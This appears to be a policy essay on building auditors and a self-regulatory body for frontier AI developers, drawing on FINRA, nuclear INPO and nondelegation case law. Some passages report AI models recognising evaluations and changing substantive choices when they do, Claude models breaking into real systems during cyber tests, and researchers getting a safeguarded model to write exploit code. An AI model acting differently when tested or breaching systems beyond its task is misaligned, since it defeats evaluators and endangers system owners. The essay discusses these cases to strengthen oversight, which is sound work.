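Charging investors instead would have been difficult, because anyone can use public ratings without paying. Reformers settled for smaller changes. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for their work upfront, and Dodd-Frank restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

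Congress could avoid this outcome for AI by writing the assignment system into the statute rather than asking an agency to consider one. Acting early would be easier, because the auditors that developers hire under the White House accord will soon have clients they do not want to lose.

### What could work for AI evaluators

Random assignment is the most promising remedy, and it does not require a single body. The FRONTIER Act could keep its licensed verifiers and let the Under Secretary assign one to each developer at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI, where three years might be reasonable. With only a few verifiers, conflicts of interest would sometimes leave one or two candidates, but keeping the choice away from the developer matters more.

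Assigning certifiers to developers would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, since a developer could no longer leave a slow or incompetent certifier. The supervisor could restore some of that competition by giving more work to certifiers that do well when their work is re-checked, so that they compete to impress the supervisor instead of the developer.

Pooled fees are easy to arrange in principle, and Thomas's levy on computing power could supply the money. The fee has to cover the cost of a thorough test, or certifiers will test less thoroughly even when nobody is pressuring them to pass a firm.

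The people who do re-checks should have no interest in winning the certifiers' clients. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the re-checks were not allowed to serve as those plants' auditors. CAISI or the national laboratories could do re-checks better than a rival verifier could. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order a second assessment, so the bill would mainly need to make some of these assessments random and routine.

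Accuracy bonuses would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can check a smoke reading to within a small margin, but two honest teams can reach different conclusions about a model because one tried harder or had a better idea. A bonus based on agreement with the second team might teach certifiers to guess what it would find. Paying bonuses only for finding dangers that the supervisor had planted would be safer.

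### A trial for AI

A trial that improved on Gujarat's would test the remedies separately. The supervisor could randomly divide assessments into four groups, with the certifier either chosen by the developer or assigned at random, and with or without announced re-checks. All certifiers would get the same fee, so higher pay could not explain the result. Every group would include some models with a planted danger, and the main measure would be how often certifiers passed them.

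If the effects were as large as in Gujarat, where false passes fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%, the trial would need roughly 40 models with planted dangers in each group, or 160 in total. It would need more if results from the same certifier tended to be alike. Five developers that each released four important models a year would take eight years to produce 160, even if the trial could use every one.

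The trial would therefore have to rely mostly on smaller models and products built from them. It would probably show whether letting firms choose their certifier makes AI evaluators lenient, and whether re-checks alone can prevent that. It might still understate leniency toward frontier developers, because losing a small client would hurt a certifier less than losing Google or OpenAI. The supervisor could partly correct for this by including some certifiers that get most of their income from one or two clients.

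## Whether an AI certifier could see enough and keep up

Random assignment and pooled fees would make certifiers more willing to report a dangerous model, but their ability to find one depends on what developers have to show them and how much time they have to review it.

### What the older bodies can demand

| | Records | Visits | What it samples | If the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Documents and testimony | Usually arranged, sometimes a surprise | Trades and customer accounts | Suspension, then a bar or expulsion |
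| UL | Factory test records | Surprise | Products from the line | Loss of UL's mark |
| Joint Commission | Patient and staff records | Surprise | Care of individual patients | Loss of accreditation |
| Notified bodies (medical devices) | Design and purchasing records | Yearly, plus a surprise visit every five years | Finished devices | Loss of certificate |
| PCAOB | Audit files and testimony | Arranged | Audits, by risk and at random | Loss of registration |
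| METR at Anthropic | What Anthropic agrees to show | Desks in Anthropic's office | What Anthropic agrees to show | Bad publicity |

UL and the Joint Commission get their access by contract, just as METR does, but companies have more to lose by refusing them. A factory that turned away UL's engineer would lose a mark it needs to sell heaters, while Anthropic could turn METR away and keep selling Claude. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes AI companies granting access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements, one release at a time. If Congress made a certificate a condition of sale, developers would have to let certifiers in. Certifiers would still need a legal right to particular records, because developers could otherwise choose which ones to show.

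Outsiders have often seen little of a model before its release. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through the developer API, with a little extra information from Anthropic. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to estimate an upper limit on its abilities.

Access improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what the six evaluators publish, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

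Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about authority, since federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs whether or not the bank agrees. But METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

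### What METR saw at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models, as of July 15, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic published one version of the report and kept a fuller one for internal use.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions.

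The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

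The withheld examples did not change the verdict, but they weakened one of the reasons for it. The main remaining reason, limited capability, gets weaker with each new model. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted monitoring too much, and monitoring matters most once models are more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues also could not learn what the internal version left out.

METR had much better access in its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, whereas a brokerage could not cancel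 part of a FINRA examination.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers. METR was still able to list what was missing. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies.

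The access produced a judgment that Anthropic might not have volunteered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, and that it is premature to talk of "auditing" while methods remain unsettled. A statute could meet part of this objection by giving the supervisor everything the certifier saw, even if the public gets only a summary.

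### What a certificate would cover

Unlike a heater, an AI model can get new safeguards and surrounding software after release, so its certificate may soon be out of date.

Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring rather than a "snapshot", meaning one benchmark result for one model at one time. They also want any new body to say plainly that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and they want its charter to require regular revision of its methods.

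A one-time test of an AI model goes out of date, but certifying the developer's processes can also miss problems. TÜV Rheinland certified the processes of the breast-implant maker PIP while PIP was filling implants with the wrong gel. A process certificate would need to be backed by regular tests of actual models. A "provisional" certificate could also mean little in practice, since a hospital buying software will probably treat it as a full one. It would mean more if it expired after a few months or allowed only limited uses.

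A certificate that covered only released models would also miss some of the most capable ones. On July 15, Anthropic's most capable model overall was "Model 2", which it used only internally. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety evaluations too, and would have examiners audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Outside scrutiny of internal use has some precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies.

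Models can also recognize tests. Anthropic analyzed the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts (records of what a model did in a session), it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behavior, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

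Volkswagen's engineers installed software that let its diesel cars recognize emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Surprise visits would not solve this, because the model reacts to a test's content, regardless of when the test takes place. A certifier would need records of ordinary use as well as test results.

Those records are enormous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. It missed a set of transcripts that staff came across while gathering material for METR, and that set contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

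Random sampling, which works for heaters, would fail here. If each of the four incidents appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. A certifier would need to search the whole archive with its own software and check that the archive was complete.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

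- AAL-1 takes weeks. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The proposal treats this as the best current practice and a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 takes months. Auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The leading developers should reach this level soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

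METR's October review was probably no higher than AAL-1 because it relied on one company document. Its eleven weeks inside Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 but covered a narrower subject.

Some of the proposal's co-authors work for METR and UL Solutions, which could gain work from it, but it openly describes the limits of auditing. Even the level of audit it recommends for leading developers could not rule out that a company was hiding evidence, as PIP did. A certificate should state the level of audit behind it, so that buyers do not take a few weeks of auditing as proof that the company is honest.

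### Keeping up with new models

The older bodies set a slow pace. The table gives one example of a rule change for each:

| | Rule change | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Up to 240 days after publication, if the SEC uses every extension | Examinations cover about three in ten firms a year |
| UL | Roughly two months for the hoverboard tests | At least four factory visits a year for most appliances |
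| Joint Commission | About six months for its 2025 cuts | Several days on site, then usually 60 days for corrections |
| Notified bodies (medical devices) | Five years for the EU's 2017 law | 13 to 18 months for a certificate |
| PCAOB | 31 months from adopting its quality-control standard to the effective date | About 20 months from a company's year-end to the inspection report |

Anthropic released Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between early June and early November 2026, a new model every five or six weeks. By the time Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the July models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were already out. METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only 17 days after the one for Mythos 5.

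An eleven-week assessment like METR's would span about two Anthropic releases, so a certifier could not examine the whole company before each one. It could do a full assessment once or twice a year and a shorter check before each release, within the 30 days Hassabis suggests. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also favored periodic assessments of whole companies over testing one model at release. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after serious incidents and automated monitoring of fast-changing software. Under their proposal, audit findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption stopped being true. That is better than a fixed expiry date if a developer changes its model the week after an audit.

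Certifiers would also compete with developers for the same few experts. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

### Secret findings and a target for spies

A FINRA examination may reveal that a brokerage cheats its customers, but Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and colleagues note that none has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI examiner, by contrast, may learn how a model can break into a power grid, and a detailed account of that finding would help an attacker.

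One proposal calls for three tiers of disclosure: unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Similarly, when mock attackers test the guards at nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the overall results without describing the weaknesses.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that officials tend to classify more and more without defined limits. A statute should therefore require publication of the verdict, the assurance level and the number of serious findings. Classification would also make problems harder to fix. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the necessary security clearances, so some of a developer's safety staff might be unable to read about a flaw in their model.

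A body with early access to every leading developer's models would also attract spies. Financial regulators have had a mild version of this problem. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and read companies' results before publication. The SEC later charged nine defendants with making at least $4.1 million by trading on the information. A thief who got into an AI certifier could learn about several developers' unreleased models, their weaknesses and the secret tests meant to find those weaknesses.

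The certifier could reduce the damage by testing models on each developer's own premises and keeping no copies. METR's staff already use Anthropic's equipment. But a developer that supplies the computers may be able to see the tests and train its next model to pass them. The certifier could instead run the most sensitive tests in a government facility, with a separate team for each developer so that one spy could not learn everything.

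The tests can also go wrong. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. A supervisor should inspect a certifier's test environment before letting the certifier handle models with safeguards removed.

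### Re-checking a certifier that knows more

A supervisor with fewer experts than the certifier may not be able to judge a difficult assessment. It could still test the certifier by planting faults for it to find, because hiding a fault takes less skill than discovering an unknown one. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the supervisor would also need to re-check real assessments.

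An AI version of Medicare's validation survey could work like this:

1. Developers keep an exact copy of every certified model, including internal ones, along with its safeguards and usage records.
2. The supervisor picks some assessments at random and others because of their risk.
3. A second team from a national laboratory gets the same access and time but does not see the certifier's findings.
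4. The supervisor compares the two lists and asks a panel to settle disagreements about which problems are serious.
5. It publishes how many serious problems each team missed.

The second team would have to finish before the release of an open-weight model, but it could work after the release of other models, since their developers can still withdraw them.

The supervisor could use the comparison to estimate how many problems both teams missed, even without understanding every finding. Suppose the certifier finds 12 serious problems, the second team finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The certifier found six of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all problems. If its 12 are 60% of the total, there would be about 20 problems. The two teams found 16 different problems between them, so roughly four would remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations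 in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both use the same tests, they will miss the same problems and the estimate will be too low, so the second team should choose its own methods. The supervisor should also have two laboratory teams test some of the same models to get the baseline that Medicare's disparity rates lacked.

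## Whether penalties would be credible against a handful of developers

A certifier that finds a dangerous model still needs a way to make the developer act. When FINRA expels a brokerage, its customers can move to one of thousands of others. Perhaps a dozen companies build models near the frontier, and some of them supply the government. Closing one would disrupt hospitals, banks and agencies that had done nothing wrong. The developer would know this, so it might not take the threat of closure seriously.

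### Who gets the heaviest penalty

FINRA expelled 20 firms from 2020 to 2025, or about one in every thousand members a year. It does not break the figure down by firm size, but no major Wall Street brokerage was among them. Chance alone could explain that, because 2,832 of FINRA's 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025 were small (150 brokers or fewer) and 155 were large (FINRA, 2026). If FINRA had picked 20 firms at random, it would have expelled about 18 small ones and one large one. But the large firms employ 83% of brokers, so expelling one would affect far more customers than expelling a small one.

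In ordinary cases, enforcement against large firms looks weaker. InvestmentNews reported that the law firm CSG Law found FINRA brought 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, 27% more than the year before, while actions against large firms fell by over 30%. FINRA disputes CSG Law's figures for the longer-term trend. Kahn quotes a former FINRA enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who thinks some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations".

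FINRA has milder penalties, but it does not always use them. It can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" to warn investors. In the first year it applied the label to no firms, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms and may have counted generously, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

Hospitals also rarely face the harshest penalty. Armour's 2017 investigation found that the Joint Commission revoked the accreditation of fewer than 1% of hospitals that were violating Medicare's requirements. Part of the reason may be that patients also suffer if their local hospital loses its Medicare funding.

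Europe's notified bodies only had to start recording suspended and withdrawn certificates in a central EU database in May 2026, so there is no good long-term count of them. One case shows that these bodies can act against a large company. In December 2018 the French notified body GMED declined to renew Allergan's certificate for textured breast implants, and Allergan withdrew them across Europe. Surgeons could use other implants, and Allergan could keep selling its smooth ones. An AI body could similarly refuse to certify one model without closing its developer.

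### One audit firm dies and another is spared

After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, GAO traced nearly 1,100 of the firm's listed clients and found that about 87% had moved to one of the four remaining large firms. The heaviest possible penalty against one firm had therefore made the other four even harder to punish.

In 2005, KPMG admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters that cost the government at least $2.5 billion. A conviction might have left only three large audit firms. The Justice Department instead agreed to drop the charge if KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales acknowledged that convicting a company can hurt innocent workers and the national economy. Prosecutors also charged former KPMG partners, but a judge dismissed most of those cases because the government had pressured KPMG to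 stop paying their legal fees.

The settlement was a serious punishment, but it showed the other large firms that they were probably too important to destroy. Frontier developers could draw the same conclusion about themselves.

Even a short suspension can do more damage than a regulator intends. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended most audit work at ChuoAoyama, a PwC affiliate, for two months over a client's accounting fraud. Many clients left, and the firm dissolved the next year. A suspended AI developer could lose customers even faster, because many businesses could change AI models more quickly than a listed company can change auditors.

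### How the nuclear industry polices itself

The best case for self-regulation in a small industry comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities realized that another bad accident anywhere could end the whole industry, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, a political scientist, describes its early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

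About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other utilities. The team watches people work and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The public never sees the grades, but in Rees's account INPO's president reveals them once a year to a room full of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose companies the plant endangers. A bad grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership, considers the grades when it sets them.

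INPO cannot close a plant, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can. NRC staff may read INPO's reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold from the public the reports that INPO gave it voluntarily.

Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. According to Rees, INPO warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for years, but the company's executives did little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then rejected the company's recovery plan and took its criticism to the company's board. Early in 1988 the president resigned and the chief executive announced his retirement. The plant did not restart until 1989.

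INPO probably got the company's executives removed more easily than the NRC could have, because the demand came from the rest of the industry. But the board listened only after the NRC had closed the plant. An AI body that relied on peer pressure would need the backing of a regulator with similar power.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply in INPO's first decade, but INPO can't take all the credit because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both INPO and the NRC missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

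### Do AI developers share a fate?

Reactor owners had good reasons to care about one another's mistakes. In the 1980s most were regional monopolies, so they gained no customers when another company's plant closed. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they also have to help pay for one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds a plant's own insurance, every owner can owe up to about $158 million for each of its reactors.

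AI developers share part of this risk, because a catastrophe caused by one model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, and each would make a lot of money if a rival's best model were off the market for a month. An AI version of INPO's meeting might produce more accusations than shame, and a developer could dismiss its rivals' criticism as self-interested.

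Congress could copy the Price-Anderson Act and make each developer pay part of the damage from any AI catastrophe. Five developers that owed $10 billion each would raise $50 billion. That would not cover the damage from a pandemic, but it would give each company a stronger reason to worry about the others' safety tests.

### How the Commerce Department switched off Fable 5

The government showed in June 2026 that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defense. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon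 took the finding to the White House, even though it is one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

According to an official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to anyone outside the United States or any foreigner inside it, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced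 AI.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. It later found that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign hackers.

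Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let a first group use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 days by the count in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

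The order worked as a threat partly because it covered only two models, which ran on servers Anthropic controlled. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But the order had wider costs:

- Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter against the controls, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.
- European politicians of rival parties called for less dependence on American AI, as AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes.
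- Anthropic warned investors that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm", Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported.

Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. That is a fair demand, since Commerce had published no standard that Fable 5 had failed.

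### Penalties short of a shutdown

Thomas would let the SRO impose lighter penalties and leave suspensions of released models and large fines mainly to the supervisor.

| Penalty | Who could impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests or closer monitoring | SRO | Cheap for a rich developer |
| Delayed release | SRO, if the law requires its approval | Rivals benefit |
| Limits on use | SRO or supervisor | Hard to enforce on downloaded models |
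| Loss of a personal license | SRO | May hit the wrong person |
| Procurement ban | Government | Agencies lose a tool they need |

Delaying a model's release is probably the most useful of these penalties. Developers release new models so often that a 30-day delay would hurt them, but customers could keep using the models they already have. Rivals would benefit from the delay, so their representatives should not vote on whether to impose it.

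Limits on use are also practical for models that run on a developer's own servers. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic already redirects it to an older model, and a regulator could require the same for one dangerous ability.

The penalty should depend on how serious the flaw is. Anthropic has proposed scoring techniques for bypassing safeguards on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if other models could provide the same ability. That would justify a deadline for a fix, but not a shutdown. Anthropic proposed this scale just after losing two models for 18 days, so someone else should set the thresholds.

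Fines would have to be much larger than FINRA's. All of FINRA's fines in 2025 totaled less than 0.01% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026. Setting fines as a percentage of revenue, as the EU does, would make more sense.

Thomas also suggests that the SRO could require a license for the safety officers who sign off on evaluations. FINRA's record supports penalties on individuals, since it bars people far more often than it expels firms. But a safety officer may have little say over a release. The executive who approves it should need a license too, or the developer could blame the officer and carry on as before.

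Only the government can stop its own agencies from buying a model, and Thomas suggests that it could buy only from developers that follow approved SRO standards. But a government will struggle to boycott a developer for long if it needs that developer's models. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Bove traces the label to Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for surveillance and autonomous warfare, so it was not a penalty for a failed safety test. By late June federal agencies were among the first users to regain access to Mythos 5.

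### Developers beyond reach

A foreign developer with no American staff or government contracts has much less to lose. Under Thomas's ban on uncertified foreign models, it would lose only its American customers. With open-weight models, the SRO would have to act before release or take action against the companies that deploy them.

Chinese models also limit how severely an SRO can treat American developers. The German Marshall Fund notes that the best of them reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. If penalties take American models off the market too often or for too long, some customers will switch to models that no American body supervises. This is a reason to keep penalties narrow and brief, but a weaker reason to avoid them altogether, because a bank or hospital could not easily switch to an uncertified model if the law required certification.

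In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Oversight would then reach foreign developers through their own governments, but a single lenient country could approve a dangerous model for everyone, as a single lenient notified body could approve a dangerous medical device. Kahn points out that a government could also build a dangerous model for its own military and never sell it, so the threat of losing the American market would not deter it.

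## What the US Constitution allows a private regulator to do

If a private AI regulator fined or blocked an American developer, the developer would probably sue. Its most obvious argument would be the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets private parties use government power only if a public agency stays in control. The doctrine would not affect the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in September, because no law would require developers to obey that authority. The doctrine would matter if Congress made membership or certification compulsory.

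### Two coal cases and the modern test

In 1935 Congress let large coal producers and their miners set maximum working hours for the industry. If producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on a limit with representatives of most of their miners, smaller companies had to follow it too, and no official had to approve the limit. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and struck down the law because it gave some companies power over their competitors.

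Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new law, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

Lower courts still use the 1940 reasoning. They ask whether the private body is subordinate to an agency that supervises it and can approve, reject or change its decisions. For rules, the agency's legal power matters more than how often the agency uses it. The SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules therefore helps FINRA in court even though the SEC seldom uses it. In EU law, by contrast, the main question since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 has been whether the delegated powers are clearly defined and open to review.

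### The fight over horse racing

Appeals courts disagree most clearly about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Congress copied much of the Authority's law from the one governing FINRA but left out the supervising agency's power to rewrite rules. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's policy choices.

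The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Authority's rulemaking power in November 2022 for this reason. Congress gave the FTC the missing power six weeks later. Since then, the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have accepted the Authority's rulemaking.

The three appeals courts disagreed about enforcement. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits found that the FTC had enough control over it, because the FTC could review penalties afterward and write rules limiting how the Authority investigates. The Fifth Circuit ruled in July 2024 that this was not enough. The Supreme Court put that decision on hold in October 2024, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* describes. In June 2025 the Court set aside all three decisions and told the appeals courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided.

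*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set what telecom companies must pay. TDN's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go* (2026) reports that the Court voted 6–3 to uphold the arrangement and rejected the claim that the FCC had given the company too much authority. The estimates take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, so default approval after a short deadline can apparently be lawful. But a company that estimates costs has much less discretion than one that decides whether an AI model is safe.

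In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the racing law again in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit again struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, objected that the Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue people "all without the FTC's say-so". The FTC could cancel a fine later, but by then the Authority had already searched the barn, and if a case settled, the FTC might never review the penalty. Duncan compared this to a city letting private car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, where the enthusiasts would be enforcing the speed limit even if the mayor could cancel the tickets.

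The comparison works well for searches, because later review cannot undo a search. It also fits the Authority's power to sue, in which the FTC has no role. But the Sixth Circuit reasonably replies that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to get FTC approval before enforcing. If the FTC's unused power to change the Authority's rules is enough to make the Authority's rulemaking lawful, an unused power to demand advance approval might be enough for enforcement. However, the statute gives enforcement to the Authority, and an agency may not be able to take it back by writing a rule. An AI statute could avoid this dispute by giving the supervisor a veto over enforcement from the start.

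Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court on May 15 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Justice Department filed its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) on August 28. Unless the Court settles the disagreement between the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, the result of a lawsuit against an AI body could depend on where the developer files it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters in Texas and could probably sue there. Most other frontier developers are in California, where neither circuit's decision is binding.

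### Alpine's case against FINRA

In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, of charging customers unreasonable fees and misusing their assets. A FINRA panel ruled against Alpine in March 2022 and ordered it to stop these practices and repay more than $2.3 million. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA later concluded that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times. In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case in which it could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision.

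Alpine had already sued FINRA, and it asked the courts to stop the fast-track case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. Brokerages have to belong to FINRA, so if Alpine had been expelled immediately, it would probably have gone out of business before the SEC reviewed its case.

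The ruling was a narrow, preliminary decision about expulsion. The court thought Alpine was unlikely to win its nondelegation argument against FINRA's ordinary disciplinary cases. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the majority did not decide whether the government must appoint FINRA's officials. FINRA changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion now takes effect only after SEC review.

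The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* points out that the Trump administration had opposed the appeal only on the ground that the case was at too early a stage, without defending FINRA's structure.

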